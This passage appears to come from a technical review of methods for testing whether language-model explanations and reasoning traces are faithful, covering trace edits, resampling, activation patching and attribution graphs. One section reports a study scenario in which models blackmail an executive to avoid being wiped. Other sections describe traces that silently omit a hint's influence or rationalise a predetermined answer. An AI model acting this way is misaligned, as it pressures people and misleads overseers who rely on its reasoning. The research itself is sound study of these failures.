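Since these tests produce a score, developers can also use them as a training signal. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether this was to be helpful or to take credit. If adding "secretly" changes the answer to "take credit", the explanation should mention the word. If the answer stays the same, it should not. The reward for each explanation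 is

r = 1 if (answer changed) = (word mentioned), otherwise 0

The model writes 16 explanations for each question, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Half the training cases have influential insertions, so that a model that always or never mentions the insertion would earn no more than one that guesses.

Phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen after training on random words. Cheah and colleagues report that it reached 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen after training on opinions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". They give the same two figures for a different experiment, in which the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer, so one pair may be a mistake. The models in that experiment learned to detect the influence but still left it out of their explanations.

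The improvement carried over to datasets that Cheah and colleagues had kept out of training, but hardly at all to the other type of insertion. Llama scored 0.18 on opinions after training on random words. Training on opinions did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. The reward also depended on which insertions had changed the original model's answers. If the model's answers shifted during training to match those old labels, the score would rise without any improvement in the explanations. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not measure how far the answers had shifted.

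Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained much larger models with a reward based on whether a second language model could read the reasoning trace and predict the first model's answer to a related question. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its trace, and training favoured the rewritten version when it led to a correct prediction. In tests with hints, the second model became 35 points more accurate at telling whether a hint had influenced the answer. On ordinary related questions, which are closer to those Mayne and colleagues used, its accuracy rose by only 2 points.

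The large gain probably arose because Hase and Potts produced the training examples by instructing the model to rewrite its trace to state the hint's influence outright. The trained model also disclosed the influence of hints that were not in the training set, but not of hints against an answer. A bank that trained its model to disclose the effect of a recommendation could therefore still miss the effect of a warning. The training also doesn't aim to make a model ignore hints. A model could defer to the professor as often as before and earn full reward for saying so.

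## Tests that change the written reasoning

A researcher can also keep the question the same and change the reasoning trace, which the model takes as input when it writes the answer. Changing a step tests whether the later steps and the answer depend on it.

### Five ways to change a trace

Suppose an applicant earns 2,600 euros a month, pays 800 in rent, and wants to borrow 3,600 euros and repay it over 12 months without interest. Asked how much she will have left each month, a language model writes:

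1. The monthly repayment is 3,600 ÷ 12 = 300.
2. Rent and repayment together come to 800 + 300 = 1,100.
3. That leaves 2,600 − 1,100 = 1,500.
4. Check: 2,600 − 800 = 1,800, and 1,800 − 300 = 1,500.
5. So she will have 1,500 euros left.

*Truncation* means cutting the trace short and making the model answer at once. If the model answers 1,500 after step 2, it didn't need to write the later steps, and if it answers 1,500 with no trace, it didn't need to write any steps.

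To *insert a mistake*, a tester could change the 300 in step 1 to 400, delete everything after it and let the model continue. An answer of 1,400 suggests that the model used the wrong figure. If the answer is still 1,500, the model either ignored the figure or corrected it, and the new text may show which.

*Paraphrasing* keeps the meaning and changes the words, for example to "each instalment is 300 euros". If the answer changes, the exact wording influenced it in a way that a reader would not notice.

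*Deletion*, the easiest test to misread, removes one step and keeps the others. Without step 3, the model can still copy 1,500 from step 4 or step 5, so the answer will probably stay the same even if the model worked it out in step 3. If the researcher also removes everything after step 3 and lets the model continue, it may write step 3 again. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing any single step changed the answers to 486 medical questions less than 2% of the time. That could mean the steps had no effect on the answers, or that the traces contained repeated information.

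*Resampling* means generating many continuations from just before a step and many from just after it. If 70 of 100 continuations reach 1,500 from the start, and 95 of 100 do so after step 1, then step 1 raised the chance of that answer by 25 percentage points. This compares the step with whatever else the model might have written at that point. A model that always gets the repayment right will therefore show no effect for step 1, even though changing its 300 to 400 might ruin the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, accept that a step can be logically necessary and still add nothing to the probability of the answer.

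### The first results

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced several of these tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and the traces averaged only four sentences.

Having a trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. The tasks ranked in almost the same order by how often a mistake inserted in the trace changed the answer. In one algebra problem, Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the trace. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

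A trace can also affect answers without improving them much. On logic questions, traces raised accuracy by only one point, but the answers depended on them more than in any other task except algebra.

Two further tests checked whether the model used the trace in hidden ways. Replacing the trace with rows of dots, which gave the model as much text to process but no reasoning, did not raise accuracy on any task. Paraphrased traces gave about the same accuracy as the originals. Both results suggest the benefit came from the meaning of the traces, at least in this model.

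Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, a trace changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, the trace had less effect for larger models and easier sums. Models apparently rely less on a trace when they can do the task without one.

### Plans matter before they produce an answer

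Modern traces can run to hundreds of sentences, and truncation is a poor way to find the important ones. A sentence such as "I'll convert the number to decimal first" may determine everything that follows, but if the trace is cut right after it, the model has to answer before doing the conversion.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, therefore compared truncation with resampling. They took 10 hard mathematics problems and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and collected one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem. For every sentence S, they generated 100 continuations with S in place and 100 from the point just before it. Since the model often writes S again in other words, they kept only those replacements that differed in meaning:

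importance of S = D(answers when a different sentence replaces S ‖ answers when S stays)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the test of concepts in a question.

Calculations appeared to matter most with truncation, while plans and expressions of uncertainty, including sentences in which the model goes back on an earlier step, mattered more with resampling. In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits are needed for the base-16 number 66666. It first works towards 20 by counting four binary digits for each of the five 6s, but the leading 6 needs only three, so the answer is 19. In sentence 13 the model begins converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reach 19 rises sharply, a turning point that truncation misses.

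Bogdan and colleagues sampled only 20 traces from one model, and they acknowledge that their measure does not fully handle answers the model could reach in several ways.

### Sentences that come back

The same problem affects resampling if the model drops a sentence but makes the same point later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resample again each time the content reappears. They call the number of rounds needed to remove it the sentence's *resilience*, and they measure the sentence's effect only on continuations that contain none of its content.

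One test uses a scenario in which an AI system reads in a company's emails that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. In some runs, models threaten to expose him. Their written reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which suggest an obvious explanation, that the models threaten him to avoid being wiped.

In traces from four models, sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the blackmail rate. Sentences that set out the plan were harder to remove and had larger effects. This is good evidence that the self-preservation sentences did not cause the blackmail, but weaker evidence against a role for self-preservation itself, because the emails about the wipe remained in the prompt and could have influenced the plan without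 any such sentence in the trace. Macar and colleagues also present the result as a null finding, not as proof that self-preservation played no part.

They also found that adding handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns barely changed the rate of blackmail. When they resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with that meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some kinds of sentence blackmail stopped entirely. The models often ignored or quickly overwrote sentences that didn't fit the surrounding text. So a handwritten mistake may have no effect on an answer because it looked out of place, not because the model ignores its trace.

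### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step *decorative* if it looks useful but has almost no effect on the answer. They alter a step by making small random changes to its numbers, then force an answer straight after it. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too:

score = ½ (|N| + |S|)

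N is how much altering the step lowers the probability of the original answer when the earlier steps are intact, and S is how much it lowers that probability when the earlier steps are not intact.

Step 4 of the loan trace shows why both are needed. With steps 1 to 3 intact, altering the check might lower the probability of 1,500 only from 97% to 95%, because the model can take 1,500 from step 3. Deletion would miss the check's influence for the same reason. With steps 1 to 3 altered, the probability of 1,500 might be 60% if the check is intact and 10% if it is altered as well. The score is then ½ (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26.

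Zhao and colleagues count a step as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability by half a percentage point or less on average. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some decorative steps were checks, in which the model appears to verify its work but would give the same answer if the check had a different result.

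The score has the weakness that Bogdan and colleagues found in truncation, because forcing an answer straight after a plan understates the plan's effect. But most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, so plans can't account for most of these figures. Zhao and colleagues also removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps all at once, and accuracy held up well, whereas removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Removing many steps together is a stronger test than removing them one by one, because a step's backups are likely to go too. (They then trained a model on the shortened traces and report a 66% cut in length. Their figures for the mathematics problems, 732 tokens before and 488 after, amount to a cut of one third.)

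In many traces, the decorative steps come at the end. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, truncated traces after each sentence and found that the model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 typically reached this boundary after 13% to 23% of the trace, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The text after the boundary still contained many doubts and rechecks.

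To test whether that later text mattered, they changed 20% of the numbers in it, and the answer stayed the same in 95% of cases. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, it stayed the same in only 61%. The comparison is biased towards their conclusion, though, because they kept the earlier text intact when they altered the later text, but removed the later text when they altered the earlier text. Changing half the numbers in the later text changed 28% of the answers, so that text can influence the answer even if it normally only confirms it.

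Readers can't easily tell which steps in a trace influenced the answer. Du and colleagues describe two sentences from one geometry trace, each of which raises the possibility of an earlier error. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the model's final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. The researchers asked language models to pick out the influential steps in such traces from the text alone. The best model scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Training helped with traces that ended in a wrong answer, but on correct ones the trained models still reached only 10% to 20% of that maximum. The study tested language models, not people, but the result gives little reason to think that a user can tell from reading a trace which steps affected the answer.

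### Does a hard task force the model to use its trace?

Some researchers conclude that a trace is not an explanation. Du and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Mosh Levy and others argue that a trace is better regarded as the external state of a computation than as a text that communicates something. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that decision-makers treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate rather than as accounts of how the model decided.

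Others reply that whether a model relies on its written reasoning depends on the task. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next word. If a problem takes more successive steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes it hard for a model to hide what it is doing from someone who monitors its written reasoning. On this view, researchers should expect to find written steps that don't affect the answer when they test strong models on easy questions.

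Two studies from 2026 support the second view. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at many points and forced the models to answer at each one. They also had a second language model read each partial trace and report the answer reached in the text, if any. On general exam questions, which mostly require recall, the forced answers usually matched the final one long before the second model could identify it. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's forced answers and the second model's reports improved at almost the same rate, so the written reasoning tracked DeepSeek-R1's progress toward an answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap between the two shrank on the harder questions but did not close.

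Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted mistakes into traces that had led to correct answers and let three small models continue. The table shows how often the final answer was then wrong, with the model's ordinary accuracy on the task in brackets:

| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions | Harder reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
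| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed mistakes more often on tasks that were harder for them. The kind of mistake doesn't explain this, since changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics but 64.5% on multi-step arithmetic. The automatic labels put Gemma's rate for the puzzles at 44%. People who checked a random sample of its results put it at 24%, which was still the highest of the three tasks.

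Difficulty is only part of the explanation. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics is close to Gemma's on the puzzles, but Llama followed the mistakes less than a third as often. The DeepSeek model followed few mistakes on any task, perhaps because its training had taught it to check its work. A model that corrects an error is using its trace, so a low figure in the table does not always mean that the model ignored its trace. It is unclear how often the models corrected mistakes and how often they ignored them. Among the continuations that ended correctly, the share classified as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the language model that sorted the cases.

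Scalena and colleagues found that model family affects the amount of decorative text more than question difficulty does. This conflicts less with the other results than it seems to, because they excluded every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed many of the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the largest gaps.

The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the second view, that when a model can't do a task without writing, at least part of what it writes affects the answer. But whether a task requires writing depends on the model as well as the task. Du and colleagues found that the share of mathematics answers that were likely to be right from the first step onwards was 25% for the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 39% for the 8-billion-parameter version. As models improve, they will be able to do more tasks without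 writing out their reasoning. A loan decision may already be one of these tasks, since a model can say "yes" or "no" to an application without writing anything first.

The argument also doesn't refute Levy and colleagues. A model may have to store the figure 300 somewhere to subtract it later, and a trace can store it even if its sentences don't truly explain why the model used that method or gave that answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes an extreme case of mismatch between text and answer, in which a trace calculates a value matching none of the options although the model's internal state already favoured one.

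### A step can work for reasons its words do not give

Siegel and colleagues distinguish between whether an explanation reflects how the model decided and whether the answer depends on the text. The tests in this section answer the second question. Jia and Mu say so explicitly and limit their claims to the path from the trace to the answer.

Macar and colleagues collected 40 traces in which a model was given a hint that a professor favoured answer B, and chose B without mentioning the professor. They copied the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint, then let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose B, and the increase was usually gradual. The copied sentences therefore helped cause the answer, and they gave reasons from the subject matter, but none of them mentioned the professor.

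This alone doesn't show that the hint shaped the sentences, since any trace that argues for B is likely to raise the chance of B. More direct evidence is that the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues describe such traces as *nudged*, meaning that the reasoning is real but the hint affects which facts the model recalls and whether it reconsiders. A nudged trace could pass every test in this section and still omit the hint's influence.

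Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates whose CVs were identical except for names suggesting different genders and ethnicities. Resampling showed that some sentences, such as ones describing a candidate as overqualified, made rejection more likely. Sentences that helped or hurt a candidate also tended to appear at different rates for Black women and White men, though the correlation was weak (0.25). A separate regression estimated that differences in what the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the names' effect on its decisions, but this method can't distinguish a sentence that causes a decision from one that only reports it. Still, a rejected candidate could read "overqualified" and correctly take it as a cause of the rejection, without learning that the model might not have written it if the CV had a different name.

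Even the effect of a single sentence can be ambiguous. Suppose that adding "the applicant has a steady income" to a trace raises the approval rate by 30 points. The income may have mattered, or any favourable remark might have had the same effect. Paraphrasing the sentence can't separate the two explanations, because every paraphrase is equally favourable. A researcher could instead insert "the application is neatly written" and see whether approvals rise as much. If they do, the income sentence raised approvals because it was favourable, not because of what it said about income.

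## Tests that change the network's internal activity

Before a language model writes "steady income", it does a long calculation that does not appear in its trace. Researchers who can run the model themselves can look for the causes of an answer in that calculation, because they can read and overwrite every number the model computes.

The model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers called an *activation*. From one layer to the next, attention updates this list with information from earlier tokens, and blocks of artificial neurons update it using only the information already at that token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

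### Copying an activation from one run to another

*Activation patching* tests whether a particular activation affects the answer. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) describes a version with three runs. Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no" to a loan application that mentions a permanent job.

1. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model the application and saves every activation. The probability of "yes" is 90%.
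2. In the corrupted run, the researcher changes "permanent" to "temporary". The probability of "yes" falls to 20%.
3. In the patched run, the researcher uses the "temporary" version again, but overwrites the activation at one token and one layer with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers then run as usual, and the probability of "yes" rises to 65%.

The two effects are

total effect of the word = 90 − 20 = 70 points
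indirect effect through this activation = 65 − 20 = 45 points

Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where information about the job passed on its way to the answer. The effects can add up to more than 70 points because the same information passes through many layers, and restoring it at any one of them may be enough.

The map shows where the information was but not what it meant. The patched activation might represent job security, or only that something about the applicant is good, and the sentence about income was ambiguous in the same way. A patch that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because changing the answer may require patching two activations together, just as the applicant with a low balance and a short employment record had to fix both.

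The result also depends on how the input is corrupted. Some earlier researchers added random noise to the input's activations instead of changing a word. Yeo and colleagues compared the two methods on a task in which a model judges whether a statement is illogical. Changing words made the model switch its answer, while noise made it give both answers similar probabilities, as if the task had become unclear. A patch that restores the answer after noise may therefore have restored the model's ability to do the task, so it is weak evidence of which fact determined the answer.

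### Turning activations into a readable chain

A patching map is a grid of numbers that someone still has to turn into an explanation. An *attribution graph* is closer to a story. It is a diagram whose nodes are internal parts of the model, with labels such as "Texas", and whose arrows show estimates of how strongly one part affects another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

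One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". The graph has a route from "Dallas" to "Texas" and on to "say Austin", with a second route from the word "capital". This looks like a two-step inference, and the model wrote down neither step.

The difficulty in making such a graph is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a substitute network to imitate the neurons with *features*, units that are rarely active and often correspond to one recognisable concept. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million of them. Only the first step below is a direct measurement of the model:

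| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Record the model's activity on one prompt | Measurement |
| Re-express the neurons' output as features | Approximation, with "error" nodes for whatever the features miss |
| Calculate the arrows | Exact arithmetic, but on the substitute, with the model's attention held fixed |
| Remove weak nodes and arrows | A cut-off that the researchers choose |
| Name each feature | A person's reading of texts in which the feature is active |
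| Merge related features into groups | A person's judgement |

Each arrow's weight is the activity of the first feature multiplied by the strength of its connection to the second. With the default cut-off, the graph loses about nine-tenths of its nodes and a fifth of the behaviour it accounted for. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed.

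In a small test model, a substitute that replaced the neurons with features gave the same most likely next token as the original for only 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy prompts, where the model was more than 80% confident. In a graph for a single prompt, error nodes make up the difference exactly, so the output always matches. But the substitute can produce the same output through a different mechanism, so the researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis about the model.

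Holding attention fixed also leaves part of the computation unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced the answer "B" to features at that option, but it did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. An explanation based on this graph would contain true links but omit the one the reader wanted.

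### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The clearest comparison between a traced mechanism and a self-explanation comes from arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The graph instead shows paths running in parallel. Some estimate the size of the answer, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get "around 92". A separate path works out only the last digit, using a memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Combining these results gives 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The researchers found the same features active when the prompt included the follow-up question.

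Haiku's account is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to get a final 5. But the account is wrong about the carrying. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the sum of the last digits, but in the graph the size estimate does not depend on the last-digit path.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the last-digit and size paths were separate by changing the model's internal activity. When they reversed the feature for a number ending in 6, the whole last-digit path weakened, but the size estimate of "around 92" stayed mostly intact. When they reversed the features for the rough sizes of the two numbers, the size estimate weakened and the last-digit path did not. If the model had been carrying a digit into the tens column, disturbing the sum of the last digits should have disturbed the tens as well.

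Reversing the 6 made the model answer 98, as though it had added 9 to 9. Reversing the 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to 6 would have given an answer ending in 2. The researchers advise against reading much into either number.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a different process. Nothing in training required its explanation to match its method. A single sum doesn't show how often they differ, but it shows that a model can answer correctly and give a textbook explanation that doesn't describe how it got the answer.

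Reasoning traces can have the same problem in a worse form. In another case, Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had worked backwards from a target answer, choosing an intermediate value that would make the written calculation reach that answer. A reader of the trace would think the intermediate value caused the answer, when the target answer had caused the model to choose that value.

### Testing the graphs

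The researchers checked their graphs by intervening on the original model. In the Dallas example, suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and made the model name other state capitals. They then suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the supposed intermediate step, because they changed only that step and the answer changed as the explanation predicts.

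A medical example had the same design. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain below the ribs, and the model had to suggest one more symptom to ask about. It suggested visual disturbances. According to the graph, this suggestion came from features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's top suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a problem with the bile ducts, the other diagnosis in the graph.

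Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the results of these interventions, so they could not adjust a label to suit a result. The tests still have weaknesses. The procedure holds activity fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some internal effects will agree with the graph, so the team relies mainly on changes in the model's output. They also often set a feature to the negative of its usual value, although a feature's value is never below zero in normal use. As with random noise, the output might change partly because the intervention is abnormal, and not only because the feature is lost.

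Ameisen and colleagues measured how strongly features influenced each other in the model and found a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions across many pairs of features. They also made the same changes in the substitute and original models and compared the effects. These were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably from layer to layer. A single arrow is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of them, where errors can compound.

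A tested chain can also be only one of several that lead to the output. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" raises the chance of "Austin" directly as well as through "Texas". An explanation that gives only the two-step inference describes a real route but omits the direct one. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes in almost every prompt they examined, and acknowledge that their descriptions nearly always leave out part of the mechanism.

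They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. This fraction doesn't measure accuracy, because a graph could be correct but too tangled to understand, and people can find an explanation satisfying for reasons unrelated to its truth, as Lombrozo's participants did. The evidence for the published cases comes from the interventions. For the other three-quarters of prompts, nobody could write an honest narrative from the graph.

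### Comparing the causes of an answer with those of its explanation

Drawing and testing a graph takes an expert an hour or more, so it would be useful to have an automatic score for self-explanations. Yeo and colleagues propose one called Causal Faithfulness. They have a model answer a question and then explain its answer, and they use activation patching on both texts. This produces two maps, one showing which activations affected the answer and the other showing which affected the words of the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity of the maps:

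CaF = (A · E) ÷ (|A| × |E|)

A and E are the two maps written as vectors of effects. The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, so the score depends on the pattern of effects and not their overall size. Suppose three activations have effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 on the answer. If their effects on the explanation are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the score is 1, because the pattern is the same on a smaller scale. If their effects on the explanation are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the score is 0.2.

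They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, each before and after training to follow instructions, on 100 examples from each of three tasks. The table gives the score before and after that training:

| Parameters | Common-sense questions | Whether one sentence follows from another | Spotting illogical statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.13 → 0.25 | 0.08 → 0.11 | −0.06 → 0.44 |
| 9 billion | 0.18 → 0.39 | 0.26 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.40 |
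| 27 billion | 0.34 → 0.37 | 0.34 → 0.39 | 0.39 → 0.51 |

The instruction-trained version scored higher in all nine comparisons. However, the versions without instruction training had three worked examples in their prompts and the instruction-trained ones had none, so the prompts may account for part of the difference. Models with higher scores also tended to write explanations that GPT-4o rated more plausible. Yeo and colleagues urge caution about this pattern because the sample was small. Another reason for caution is that one of the rating questions was whether the explanation accurately reflected how the model had decided, which GPT-4o had no way to know.

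An older measure compares SHAP scores for the answer and the explanation in the same way. On the common-sense questions, the trained 9-billion-parameter model scored 0.89 on this measure and the 27-billion one scored 0.15, compared with 0.39 and 0.37 on Causal Faithfulness. Yeo and colleagues attribute this difference to SHAP's use of unnatural word combinations. To support this, they altered a few words so that the correct answer changed, then checked whether each method ranked those words above the rest. Patching did so in nearly 95% of cases, and SHAP in only 12% of cases with the altered statement. But the test favors patching, because patching's two inputs differ only in the altered words, so restoring those words at the first layer restores the whole original input.

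More seriously, the score doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true. Suppose a model approves the loan because of the permanent job. It could output a true explanation, that the job counted in the applicant's favour, or a false one, that the job counted against her but other facts outweighed it. Both explanations depend on the word "permanent" and might produce similar maps. Similarly, Haiku's false account of carrying depends on the numbers 36 and 59, just as its answer does. A true explanation could also score badly if the model uses a fact in one layer for the answer and in another for the explanation. A high score is therefore evidence that the explanation draws on the same internal states as the answer, but each causal link in the text still needs its own test.

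The replacement words must have the same number of tokens as the originals, and the maps cover only the text from the replaced words onwards. Each combination of token and layer needs its own run, so a 50-token application would take 2,000 runs on a 40-layer model.

### Many explanations that fit one network

An explanation that passes every intervention test may still have rivals that pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with networks small enough to search for every explanation of a given kind. One of them computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A bank could use this rule to flag an application when either the payslip or the tax return shows a job but the other does not. Two different stories describe such a check:

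- The network found that at least one document showed a job, and then ruled out that both did.
- The network looked for a job on the payslip alone, looked for one on the tax return alone, and flagged the application if it found either.

Both stories give the right output for all four possible inputs, so a researcher has to look inside the network to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues did this in two ways.

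They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute the rule after everything else is removed. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical step such as "and" or "or". The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, yet it contained 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, for a total of over 45,000 explanations.

Their second method starts with an algorithm and searches the network for its steps. To test a match, a researcher takes the value of a step from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on another. The researcher does this in both the algorithm and the network, then checks that their outputs agree. This is activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the network's output. They tried only two algorithms for this network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

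Redundancy helps explain the number of circuits. Removing the rest of the network shows that a circuit is enough to do the job, but several circuits may each be enough. The number of readings has a different cause. A neuron takes only a few distinct values on four inputs, and more than one threshold can often separate "true" from "false".

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number of explanations, but the benefit levelled off after about four rules. In a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem of having many valid explanations might not carry over to language models, which are far larger than all of these networks,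 but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear should show why.

Another weakness of the second method is that it needs a *mapping*, a rule for reading the algorithm's steps off the network's activations. If there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be, the mapping itself can perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Suppose every sum produces a different activation in Haiku. A mapping could list each activation along with whether the school method would carry a 1 for that sum. Applying this mapping would then appear to reveal the carried digit inside the model, whether or not the model computes one.

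One remedy is to allow only simple mappings, for example from a single group of neurons to a single step. Another is to test the mapping on new sums. A list has no entry for a new sum, so a mapping that keeps working must reflect some regularity in the activations. Both remedies remove bad explanations, but neither guarantees that only one is left. In the circuit search, Méloux and colleagues already required each neuron to stand for a single logical step, and their rule had only four inputs apart from small random variations, so there was little new to test on. A strict limit on mappings will also miss any step that the network represents in a complicated way.

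Méloux and colleagues discuss several other replies. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and rejecting a different account because it needs one more neuron seems arbitrary. A stricter standard would require an explanation to account for the whole network, including why the parts it leaves out make no difference. Researchers could instead accept several explanations, as physicists do with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world differently and predict the same results.

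Accepting several explanations is reasonable for the person whose application the bank flagged, because the same change to the documents would remove the flag under all of them. It is less satisfactory for an engineer who wants to repair one step, since the explanations place that step in different neurons. In the addition case, the interventions are strong evidence against carrying, because the two paths would have moved together if the network were carrying, and they did not. The interventions are weaker evidence for the parallel account, since another mechanism with two separable parts might have passed the same tests.

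### Translating activity into text

People have to name the features in an attribution graph, and newer tools are designed to avoid this step by generating a description directly. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, using a dataset of activations paired with questions and answers. This training requires examples for which someone already has a good idea of the right answer.

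Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement with two copies of the model. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate copies. The measure of accuracy is

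fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the copies ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean)

The systems in Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time and 1 is a perfect copy. The paper checks descriptions indirectly because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so there is no right answer to compare a description with.

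An accurate copy of the activation shows that the description contains information about it, but the description's sentences could still be false, because the two models could be using words as a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the training goal doesn't require the text to be readable or to relate in meaning to the activation. They keep it readable by first training both models on ordinary summaries and by penalising the model that writes the descriptions for drifting too far. The descriptions still contain invented details, such as a king whom a passage about a historical dynasty never mentions. The theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true.

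The researchers also tested a description by editing it and changing the model's activity to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with a man seeing a carrot and having to "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". Descriptions of its activity at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese". They had the second copy turn both versions back into activations, then added the difference to the model's own activation. When they added it strongly enough, this worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The description had therefore picked up something that influences the rhyme. The failures may mean that the plan is spread over other layers and tokens, or that the copies are too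 imprecise.

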